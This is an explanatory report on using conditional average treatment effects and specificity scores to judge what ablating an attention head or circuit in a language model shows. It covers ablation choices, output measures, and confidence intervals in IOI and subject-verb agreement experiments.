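# Measuring how specific a model component's effect is with conditional average treatment effects

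## What the method measures and where it comes from

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal components do. One of their most common experiments is ablation. They replace the output of one component with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, run the network again and compare the two results. If performance on a task drops, they usually conclude that the component is causally responsible for some of the computation behind that task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) questions this practice.

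A drop in average performance can hide the fact that a component matters on some inputs and does nothing on others. To measure this variation, the method uses the conditional average treatment effect, which comes from the statistics of medical and social experiments. A component may also matter just as much for unrelated tasks as for the one it is supposedly for, in which case it would be odd to call it the component for that task. The method therefore also uses a specificity score, which compares the component's effect on that task with its effect on a control task.

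### Heads, layers and the logit difference

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. This list starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from other tokens, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds the result of processing each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that remains a standard test subject, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

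Because the heads' contributions add up, a researcher can put a switch on each of them. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the attention output of a layer as a sum with one gated term for each of its $n$ heads. In simplified notation:

$$\text{attention output} = g_1 v_1(x) + g_2 v_2(x) + \dots + g_n v_n(x)$$

Here $v_i(x)$ is what head $i$ adds to the running sum on prompt $x$, and $g_i$ is a gate equal to 1 or 0. With every gate at 1 the model runs normally. Setting one gate to 0 ablates that head and leaves all the learned weights as they were. (Zero is only one possible replacement value; an average over many prompts is another.)

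Ablating a head changes the answer by two routes. The head's own addition disappears from the final sum, and every later component also receives a different running sum, so it computes something different. Researchers can work out the direct part without ablating anything. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) it is the projection of the head's addition $v_i(x)$ onto the difference between the output vectors of two candidate answers:

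$$s_i(x) = \langle v_i(x),\, d \rangle, \qquad d = W_U^{(w_+)} - W_U^{(w_-)}$$

The paper ranks heads by changes in this quantity but does not assume that these changes add up to the true effect of an intervention, because the final rescaling and later components can respond non-linearly. Measuring the total effect requires running the altered model.

This report uses two small tasks as examples. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. In subject-verb agreement (SVA), it continues a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" with a verb that agrees with the subject, here "are" rather than "is". The usual measure for both tasks is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals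 the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a logit difference of 2 means that the model gives "Mary" about 7.4 times the probability of "John". A logit difference of zero means that the two answers are equally likely, and a negative value means that the wrong answer is more likely.

Researchers can record this number for every prompt under every condition. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) does this for three kinds of ablation, each removing a different set of heads, with one of the sets chosen at random. The method requires only a table of these numbers, with one row per prompt and one column per condition.

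### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe such comparisons in the language of potential outcomes, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, used it to specify what randomisation contributes to the estimation of causal effects. The framework starts from a unit, such as a patient, and a treatment that the unit may or may not receive. Each unit has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, what happens under treatment, and $Y(0)$, what happens without it. The individual effect is the difference between them:

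$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

A textbook section, *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years on the standard treatment and one year after a new surgery, so the effect of the surgery on her is minus three years. Nobody can observe this effect, because Joyce can have only one of the two treatments. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

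The standard way round the problem is to give up on Joyce and study groups. If chance decides who gets the surgery, the two groups are alike on average before it, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average treatment effect (ATE):

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

Between the individual and the whole population lies the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the mean effect among units that share some feature $W$, such as an age bracket:

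$$\tau(w) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid W = w]$$

Mechanistic Validity, a website with a framework for judging claims about the insides of neural networks, applies these definitions to ablation. Its *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE* maps the terms as follows.

| Term | In a clinical trial | In an ablation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient | A prompt |
| Treatment | The new surgery | The component running normally |
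| Control | The standard treatment | The component ablated |
| Outcome | Years of life | Logit difference |
| Feature $W$ | Age | Distance between subject and verb, say |

The ablated run counts as the control, and the run with the component intact counts as the treatment. This coding is convenient because a positive effect then means that the component helps. It can confuse readers from medicine, where the treatment is what the researcher does to the patient, because here the researcher's intervention is the ablation.

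Four subject-verb agreement (SVA) prompts with invented numbers show how the quantities relate. The right verb is "are" and the wrong verb is "is" in all four, and the component is a single attention head.

| Prompt | Words between noun and verb | $Y(1)$ | $Y(0)$ | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | None | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| The boys | None | 2.6 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| The keys to the cabinet | Three | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
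| The boys behind the car | Three | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The ATE over these prompts is 0.75, which describes none of them. The CATE is 0.0 where the verb follows its noun directly and 1.5 where other words intervene, so the head contributes only when the model has to carry the subject's number across a gap. The ATE is an average of the CATEs, weighted by how common each input group is:

$$\text{ATE} = \sum_w P(W = w)\, \tau(w)$$

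The ATE therefore depends on both the head and the mix of prompts. If three quarters of the prompts had no gap, the ATE would fall to 0.375 even though nothing inside the model had changed. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a head with an average effect of 0.3 that might have an effect of 0.9 on syntactically complex inputs and none on simple ones. If those are the only two groups, a third of the prompts must be complex for the average to be 0.3.

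### Why both outcomes are available in a network

Each of the four prompts in the table has a value in both outcome columns, whereas a patient would have a value in only one. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" with the head's gate at 1 and records the logit difference, then does the same with the gate at 0. Subtracting one value from the other gives the individual effect, so the researcher doesn't have to infer it.

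Mechanistic Validity nonetheless repeats the textbook caution that the individual effect "is never directly observed for both conditions simultaneously". Taken literally this is true, since no single run has the head both on and off. But the caution matters in medicine because the second observation is impossible or comes too late: a patient who has had the surgery is no longer the patient who might have gone without it. van der Ster, in *Causal inference*, a student thesis, divides the ways round the fundamental problem into statistical and scientific ones, and the scientific ones include temporal stability and causal transience. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when the treatment comes. Causal transience means that an earlier treatment leaves no trace on a later measurement. An experimenter with a living subject has to argue for both. With a trained network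 they hold more or less by construction, because the weights are fixed, each run starts afresh from the prompt, and the logits are a deterministic function of the two. (Rounding on parallel hardware can shift the last digits a little.)

Researchers cannot always see both outcomes by switching something on or off. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) applies the same framework to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Seeing the other outcome then requires retraining the network, which takes too much compute when there are many settings. The fundamental problem of causal inference, that only one outcome can be observed, therefore returns because compute is limited. Chance also affects the result if the outcome is a long text that the model generates by random sampling. A logit difference at one position avoids this because the researcher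 reads it before any sampling.

Because the table has both outcomes for every prompt, each prompt serves as its own control. Researchers do not need to assign prompts at random to the normal or the ablated model, or search for pairs of similar prompts. They can also see how much the effect varies across prompts. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) argues that the ATE became popular in ordinary causal inference because it is the easiest quantity to estimate, while the variance of the effects and the probability that a treatment does harm cannot be determined without both outcomes. In the table above, the head makes the answer slightly worse on one prompt in four. A researcher who reports only the average effect in a network study is therefore choosing to leave out information they already have.

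Whether we run four prompts or forty, they are a sample from a larger population, and both the ATE and the CATE refer to that population. The effects on prompts nobody has run therefore remain uncertain. Even an exact individual effect is only the effect of replacing one component's output with one particular value, and saying what the component is for requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to stating such assumptions, although the papers commonly offered ablation effects and similar measures as support for causal claims. The ten papers were a purposive selection, but a second audit of 30 papers with two human coders had similar results.

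### An earlier use: choosing which layers to remove

The idea of a network component as a treatment is several years older than the Mechanistic Validity site. In *Model Compression for Domain Adaptation through Causal Effect Estimation*, Rotman, Feder and Reichart (2021) wanted to make BERT, a 12-layer language model, smaller without losing its ability to handle a new kind of text. They removed random sets of 4, 6 or 8 layers, 100 of each size, and estimated each set's average treatment effect on the model's predictions. They then used a regression on those effects and other information, such as accuracy on familiar text, to predict which smaller model would do best on the new text. With six layers removed, the selected models beat the next best method by up to 5.16 points of F1 (a standard accuracy score) in averages over the training domains.

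Rotman and colleagues' estimate differs from the one defined above in two ways. First, after removing layers, they reconnected the remaining ones and trained the new connections and the classifier on top for one or more passes through the data. Their $Y(0)$ therefore comes from a network that was retrained after the removal, whereas an ablated network gets no training after the ablation. Second, they measured the effect on each example as a distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so a shift from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) counts as 0.6. They could compute this distance without labels, which the new text lacked. But because it cannot be negative, it does not distinguish a layer whose removal improves the predictions from one whose removal worsens them.

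They computed the effect separately on the familiar and the new text and used both values as predictors in the regression. In this report's terms, these effects are conditional on the input's domain. All the predictors together explained between 83% and 92% of the variance in performance across the three datasets, so the figure does not show how much the treatment effects added. They wanted to decide which layers a model can do without, and did not examine whether a layer serves one task in particular.

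### The two instruments and their standing

The two instruments on the Mechanistic Validity page address that question. The site uses "instrument" to mean a concrete test that a researcher can run. The page describes each one as a short program.

The CATE script, `06_cate.py`, groups prompts by structural features such as token distance, syntax type or prompt length, and averages the individual effects within each group. For continuous features, it also fits a causal forest, an algorithm that divides the inputs into regions where the effect is roughly constant. The results show which features are associated with a larger or smaller effect. According to the page, they don't show why the effect varies or whether the researcher chose the right features.

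The specificity script, `25_intervention_specificity.py`, compares a component's effects across whole tasks rather than groups of prompts. It reports the component's on-task effect as a share of the sum of its on-task and off-task effects. The reason for this comparison comes from neuroscience. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* argues that a bottleneck is necessary for every computation that passes through it but carries out none of them in particular, so damage to one task is weak evidence of a dedicated role. A high share counts as a sign of specialisation, but it covers only the tasks tested. The example commands for both scripts use the IOI and SVA tasks and set the number of prompts to 40.

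The site deserves some caution as a source. Its taxonomy page is dated 16 May 2026, the pages that describe the method name no author, and the site is not peer-reviewed. The two scripts have no known public repository or published results. Mechanistic Validity presents the framework on its front page as a way of organising existing methods and claims no new ones. That seems fair, since the definitions are textbook statistics and the intervention is ordinary ablation, and a reader can check both without trusting the site. The site adds the particular pairing of the two tests and a set of cut-offs for reading them, but offers no data to support either.

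Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rules out summing up the quality of a claim in a single number, so the specificity share can only be one piece of evidence among several. The site's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* gives a test on the model's internal representations as the primary test of specificity and the effect of ablation across tasks as the alternative.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* shows how little anyone has measured specificity. In a 2022 study of GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together carry out the IOI task. *Case Study* calls this circuit (a set of components that jointly produce a behaviour) the most thoroughly analysed in the field, but marks its specificity as "Not tested". A grid on the page crosses three circuits with four tasks, including IOI and SVA, but only one of its twelve cells contains a figure. Even that figure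 seems misplaced. The grid lists 87% as the drop in the IOI logit difference when the circuit is ablated, while elsewhere on the page 87% is the share that the circuit recovers when everything outside it is ablated. These are different experiments, and the result of one does not determine the result of the other.

Evidence on whether components are specific therefore has to come from other ablation studies, which so far give little reason to assume that they are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were more specific but far less consistent within a task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports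 that, on fresh data, five of 144 heads had clearly larger effects on a copying task than matched control heads, but their specificity to that task was not robust.

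## Choosing the component, the ablation and the output measure

"The effect of head H" is defined only once researchers have chosen what to remove, what to put in its place and how to measure the output. The same head on the same prompts can have a large effect under one set of choices and none under another.

In the potential-outcomes framework this is a problem of consistency, the assumption that a unit which receives a treatment has the outcome that the notation assigns to that treatment. This makes sense only if the treatment has a single version or all its versions lead to the same outcome. If two surgeons operate differently and their patients fare differently, then "surgery" does not define one $Y(1)$ per patient. In an ablation study the problem lies with the control, because the ablated run supplies $Y(0)$ and there are many ways to ablate. Unlike a doctor, who may not know which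 version a patient received, the experimenter chooses the version and can state it exactly. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the ablated model as $M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a}))$, where $a$ is an internal value and $\tilde{a}$ is its replacement, which must be specified for the expression to have a value.

### Component size and token position

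Researchers ablate units ranging from a single MLP neuron to a whole layer or a set of heads, and the size of the unit can change the conclusion. Li and Subramani's models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. With one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points when the circuits consisted of heads and blocks, and 29.4 points when they consisted of neurons.

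A set of components also has its own effect, which researchers can't infer from the effects of its individual members. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, erased the subject from factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restored parts of GPT-2 XL's original computation. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 together at the last token brought back 42.6% of the lost probability, while restoring layer 30, 32 or 34 alone brought back a little over 8%. A researcher therefore has to say whether a claim is about layer 32 alone or the group of layers around it.

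Researchers can also ablate a single connection between components, called an edge, and leave the component itself running. This changes the input to one later component rather than to all of them. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit by ablating edges if its discoverers described it as a set of edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but ablated heads.

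The researcher also has to choose the token positions at which to ablate. A transformer applies each head at every token, so on "The keys to the cabinet" the head runs five times (if each word is one token). Ablating it only at "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb, removes what the head adds there. Ablating it everywhere also removes anything it added at "keys" that a later head might have copied to the last position. When Miller and colleagues evaluated the IOI circuit, ablating at every position instead of the specified ones consistently lowered its score. In a second circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions, keeping to the specified positions lowered the score sharply. So a researcher can't assume that either option is always the conservative one.

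### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Let $v(x)$ be the component's normal output on prompt $x$, and let $Y(x, a)$ be the output measure when the researcher sets the component's output to $a$. The individual effect from the previous section then becomes

$$\tau(x; a) = Y(x, v(x)) - Y(x, a)$$

It now depends on $a$. The table gives the four common choices. $D$ is a stated distribution of prompts, $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(X, a)$ is the ablated model's prediction, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are.

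| Ablation | Replacement value $a$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What is lost if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[v(X')]$ | What is lost if it adds only its average output on $D$? |
| Resample | $v(X')$, with $X'$ drawn from $D$ | What happens if it responds to some other prompt? |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}[L(M(X, a), M(X))]$ | How well can the rest of the model do with the best constant in its place? |

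*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into two parts, $v(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Here $\mu$ is the average over the reference prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. (One can also think of them as different doses of removed signal.)

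Which information counts as constant depends on the prompts in $D$. The head from the earlier example raised the logit difference on "The keys to the cabinet" from 0.4 to 2.2. Suppose it shifts the logit difference by 1.8 towards "are" on plural prompts like this one and by 1.8 towards "is" on the matching singular prompts, and that later components pass this effect on unchanged.

| Replacement value | $Y(0)$ | Individual effect |
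|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Mean over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Mean over plural prompts only | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Output on a singular prompt | −1.4 | 3.6 |

All four prompts in the earlier example had plural subjects, so replacing the head's output with its mean over those prompts would have preserved the answer instead of removing it. Zero ablation and balanced-mean ablation agree in this example only because the head's average output over a balanced set of prompts happens to be zero.

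Miller and colleagues show the same dependence in a Tracr model, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program instead of trained. At each position, the model reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection, or edge, in the model carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and then tested three search algorithms that used or approximated resampling, which seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampling and edges throughout, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

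*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* applies the same logic to IOI. Zero ablation suits a study that wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation suits one that takes this for granted and examines how the model picks the right name. In the discussion under the blog post of the same title, a reader objected that a mean over ordinary web text would work just as well as zero for the first purpose, and the authors agreed that their wording had been imprecise. Unless a study names the set of prompts used to compute the mean, "mean ablation" could refer to several different treatments.

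With resampling, $Y(0)$ depends on which prompt $X'$ supplies the replacement. The individual effect is therefore defined for a pair of prompts, and getting one number per prompt requires averaging over many draws of $X'$. This average equals the mean-ablation effect if everything after the component, including the output measure, responds linearly to the replacement value, but otherwise the two can differ widely.

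### Lost information and misleading replacements

In the last row of the table above, 1.8 of the head's 3.6 effect came from losing the plural signal, and the other 1.8 came from a false signal that the subject was singular. Li and Janson call these parts deletion and spoofing. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value makes the rest of the model process the prompt as a different one, or conflicts with the other components' output in a way that never occurred in training. Someone measuring a component's importance presumably wants only the deletion part.

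Their argument for optimal ablation goes as follows. Zero, mean and resample ablation all give the rest of the model a value that has nothing to do with the current prompt, so all three delete everything the component knew about it. If one of them still does more harm than another, the extra harm can't come from lost information. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over prompts when the constant $a$ replaces the component, and let $a^*$ be the constant with the smallest loss. For a replacement $A$ drawn independently of the prompt, the average loss is $\mathbb{E}[g(A)]$, and an average cannot be smaller than the minimum:

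$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}[g(A)]$$

Li and Janson attribute the whole difference between the two sides to spoofing. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent.

They compared the methods on single heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small doing the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. On their account, about nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect in this experiment was damage caused by inserting the zero. The methods also ranked the components differently, which matters more than if they had only scaled every effect by the same factor. They compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation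 was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The result also holds for circuits. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 edges and ablated everything else. With optimal ablation, the circuit's predictions were 62% closer to the full model's than with mean ablation and 88% closer than with resample ablation. Circuits may therefore have looked like poor explanations partly because of what researchers substituted for the rest of the model.

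This seems a good argument against reading a zero-ablation effect as lost information, but it's less clear that optimal ablation should be the default for conditional effects. The inequality holds for the loss that $a^*$ minimises, and isn't guaranteed for a different output measure such as a logit difference. The constant also depends on $D$. If every prompt in $D$ has a plural subject, the best constant encodes "plural", and the head in the example again has no effect. Because $a^*$ minimises an average loss, it will fit common kinds of input better than rare ones, so spoofing could make a head look more important in a small input group. Li and Janson note that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value may convey some information to the rest of the model.

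### How far results move between ablations

Miller and colleagues examined seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the logit difference. They had ablated heads at specific positions, using means over prompts that contain three different names. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the figure to close to 150%, according to the blog post. Using resampled values instead of means lowered it, clearly for heads but not significantly for edges. Computing the mean over more prompts gave higher scores.

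The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. The original 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the two ratios (75% and 200%) is 137.5%. On the IOI data, averaging the per-prompt ratios also gave substantially higher figures. Some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

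The clearest case of spoofing comes from a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about 33%, which is chance. When they resampled from prompts about athletes in other sports, accuracy fell to 0%, which is hard to explain by missing information alone. It fell below chance because the replacement values encoded a wrong sport.

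These scores describe what a circuit can do when everything else is off, whereas a component's effect is measured by switching off the component itself. The two results can differ. In one test in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a Llama model with only a selected set of heads left on kept 69.9% of its accuracy under zero ablation, yet zero-ablating those same heads in the full model reduced its accuracy by only 5.6%. Both experiments require a replacement value, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that this kind of choice also affects results for single heads. They corrupted a prompt, restored one head's original output and measured how far this recovered the original answer. Different heads appeared important depending on whether they corrupted the prompt with random noise or by swapping a name. Under noise, a head that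 helps with IOI appeared to hurt performance, perhaps because noise pushes activations outside their normal range.

More recent work suggests that results still depend on the choice of ablation, but that the size of this effect varies greatly between models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of the top 1% of units for a range of grammatical contrasts. The performance drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models have average activations very close to zero, so the two replacement values are nearly the same, while GPT-2's averages often differ from zero. The split into $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ predicts this pattern. The choice of ablation therefore matters unusually much in GPT-2, which is used in much of the circuit literature.

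Zero and mean ablation can give similar results for attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the spread between random subsamples of the data. Li and Subramani found that accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons, depending on the search method.

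Ablation methods that agree on the size of an effect can still disagree on how specific it is. Li and Subramani's average gap between a task's own neuron circuit and other tasks' circuits rose from 29.4 points to 36.1 under mean ablation. It rose from 19.9 to 32.2 in Llama-3.2-3B but hardly changed in Qwen3-4B. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger shift for the neurons most important to language tasks in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Counterfactual ablation of these neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and 0.4 on other tasks, a ratio of 49. Mean ablation lowered it by 6.2 and 0.6 points, a ratio of about 10. Both ratios suggest that the neurons are specialised, but the choice of ablation alone changed the ratio almost fivefold.

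*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a similar result for factual recall in GPT-2 Small. The first MLP block ranked highest under both zero and mean ablation. The paper's classification of what two groups of components do also stayed the same, but the contrast it was based on changed in size. On present evidence, changing the ablation often changes the size of a strong effect but usually not its direction. A cut-off such as "at least 80% specific" therefore means little unless the ablation is also stated.

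### Which output to measure

The outcome $Y$ also has several versions. The logit difference compares the right answer with one wrong answer. The log-probability of the right answer compares it with every other token in the vocabulary. Accuracy records only whether the right answer came first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution before ablation, $p$, with the one after it, $q$:

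$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

An invented example shows how far they can disagree. The prompt is an IOI sentence whose correct answer is "Mary", and the vocabulary has only three words.

| | Intact | Head A ablated | Head B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Logit of "John" | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Logit of "the" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logit difference | 4 | 1 | 4 |
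| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.07 | −0.41 | −1.32 |
| Most likely word | Mary | Mary | the |
| KL divergence from intact | 0 | 0.24 | 1.07 |

Head A helps the model tell Mary from John. Ablating it removes three quarters of the logit difference but leaves accuracy unchanged. Head B raises both names equally, which helps the model predict that a name comes next. Ablating it doesn't change the logit difference, but the model no longer gives the right answer. Both measures are valid, but the logit difference is better for a claim about choosing between names, although it misses any component that raises both names equally. The measured effect also depends on the type of ablation. If head B raises names by the same amount on every IOI prompt, replacing its output with the mean over IOI prompts preserves that contribution, and even accuracy will show no effect.

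Another drawback of accuracy is that it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. All five of Li and Subramani's main models solve IOI with 100% accuracy, and ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left that accuracy unchanged. The neurons may contribute nothing to the task, or they may increase the correct answer's logit margin, which stays positive without them. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the logit difference could distinguish them.

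Probability has a related problem. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), most effects are roughly additive in logits, but probability grows exponentially with the logit, so it exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere. This affected Zhang and Nanda's search for two known heads in GPT-2 Small that work against the correct name. When they swapped names, they found both heads using logit difference but only one using probability, because the probability of an already improbable answer has little room to fall.

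KL divergence detects changes anywhere in the output, including ones the researcher did not anticipate. But like Rotman and colleagues' distance between class probabilities, it is never negative, so it cannot show whether a component helps or hurts. This is a serious problem for measuring conditional effects, because a head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others would appear uniformly important.

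### What to fix before the first run

The effect needs a one-sentence definition, written before running anything and precise enough for another person to compute it. For example, the effect could be the mean logit difference on a stated set of IOI prompts with head 6 of layer 9 intact, minus the same mean after replacing that head's output at the final position with its average over 500 other prompts, each naming three different people. If the definition leaves out the position or the prompts used for the average, it could refer to several different effects.

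The researcher should ablate a head at the positions the claim covers, which means only the final position if the claim is about what the head does there, and every position if it is about the head as a whole. For a first analysis of conditional effects, it is reasonable to replace the head's output with its mean over prompts that contain the possible answers in equal numbers. The replacement value should be the same for all input groups, because otherwise a difference between groups may come from the replacement. For the same reason, control tasks should use the same ablation procedure as the target task.

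The average used for mean replacement should come from prompts other than the test prompts. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) replaced a connection's signal in a model of fly vision with its average over the test film, and found that information leaked back in. He therefore took the averages from films of motion in other directions. He also tested a fast approximation that predicts each connection's effect without ablating it. Its ranking correlated at 0.872 with the measured effects of mean replacement when it assumed the same replacement, and at 0.126 when it assumed replacement with zero.

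The logit difference works well as the main output measure, with log-probability or accuracy beside it to catch components like head B. A second ablation, also chosen in advance, shows how much of the result depends on the first. Choosing in advance guards against keeping whichever version gives the clearest picture. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another, including in a pilot experiment, and its main analysis uses zero ablation. The paper interprets a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. The same qualification applies to a specificity score computed from such drops.

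## Estimating the effect in each group of inputs

Once researchers have defined the effect, they can estimate it for different kinds of input with a few lines of code. It is harder to decide which prompts to run, how many to run, and how to interpret a difference between two averages.

### The procedure and its standard errors

1. Choose the input features and the groups before looking at any effects. For SVA, one group could contain prompts where the verb follows its noun directly, and another prompts where at least three words intervene.
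2. Sample prompts for each group from a stated source, such as a corpus or a set of templates.
3. Run every prompt twice, with the component intact and with it ablated, and record the logit difference each time.
4. Subtract the ablated value from the intact one to get the individual effect.
5. Average the individual effects within each group.
6. Attach a confidence interval to each average.
7. Test whether the groups differ from one another.

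The ablation code is worth checking before step 3. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes a natural way to code "zero out this head" that instead zeroes part of the layer's output after the model has mixed the heads together. On the paper's copying task, the effects from this version had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Running more prompts would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity without exposing the mistake.

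Let $S_w$ be the set of sampled prompts in group $w$, $n_w$ their number and $\tau_i$ the individual effect on prompt $i$. The estimate for the group is the mean:

$$\hat\tau(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{i \in S_w} \tau_i$$

Mechanistic Validity's *Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE* gives the same formula for its script, without a standard error. The usual one for a mean applies, where $s_w$ is the standard deviation of the individual effects in the group:

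$$\text{SE}(w) = \frac{s_w}{\sqrt{n_w}}$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The exact multiplier comes from the t-distribution, and is 2.05 for 30 prompts and 2.26 for 10. For the difference between groups $a$ and $b$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\text{SE}(a)^2 + \text{SE}(b)^2}$.

Running the same prompts again would give the same effects, so $s_w$ measures how much the component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, not noise between runs. The standard error estimates how far the average would typically move if the researcher drew another set of prompts from the same source. The interval therefore applies only to that source.

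### A worked example

Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a head with an effect of 0.9 on complex inputs, 0.0 on simple ones and 0.3 on average. In a hypothetical subject-verb agreement (SVA) experiment with the same effects, a researcher samples 30 long-distance prompts as the complex inputs and 60 adjacent prompts as the simple ones.

| | Prompts | Mean effect | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
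|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance | 30 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.68 to 1.12 |
| Adjacent | 60 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| Difference | | 0.9 | | 0.12 | 0.66 to 1.14 |

The difference is almost eight times its standard error, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. The researcher should test this difference directly, rather than just check whether one group's interval excludes zero and the other's includes it. For example, effects of 0.25 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.12, would fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold, although the difference between them is only 0.05 with a standard error of 0.17.

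The ATE over all 90 prompts is

$$\frac{30 \times 0.9 + 60 \times 0.0}{90} = 0.3$$

The interval for the overall average effect depends on how the researcher sampled the prompts. If they chose 30 long-distance prompts and 60 others because a third of the target population is long-distance, the standard error is 0.045 and the interval runs from 0.21 to 0.39. If they drew 90 prompts at random and 30 happened to be long-distance, the mix would also vary between draws, and the interval widens to 0.17 to 0.43.

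In ordinary text, long-distance agreement may be rarer than in this sample. If only a tenth of prompts are long-distance, the ATE is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.0 = 0.09$$

with an interval of 0.02 to 0.16. The researcher can calculate this from the existing runs by changing the weights. The two group effects stay the same, so they are easier to compare between studies than an ATE whose prompt mix nobody has stated.

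The researcher can use the same numbers to calculate how much of the variation in effects the grouping explains. The variance of the individual effects is the variance between the group means plus the average variance within groups. When a third of the prompts are long-distance, both parts equal 0.18, so distance accounts for half of the variance. The other half comes from other differences between prompts, which the researcher can look for by testing further features.

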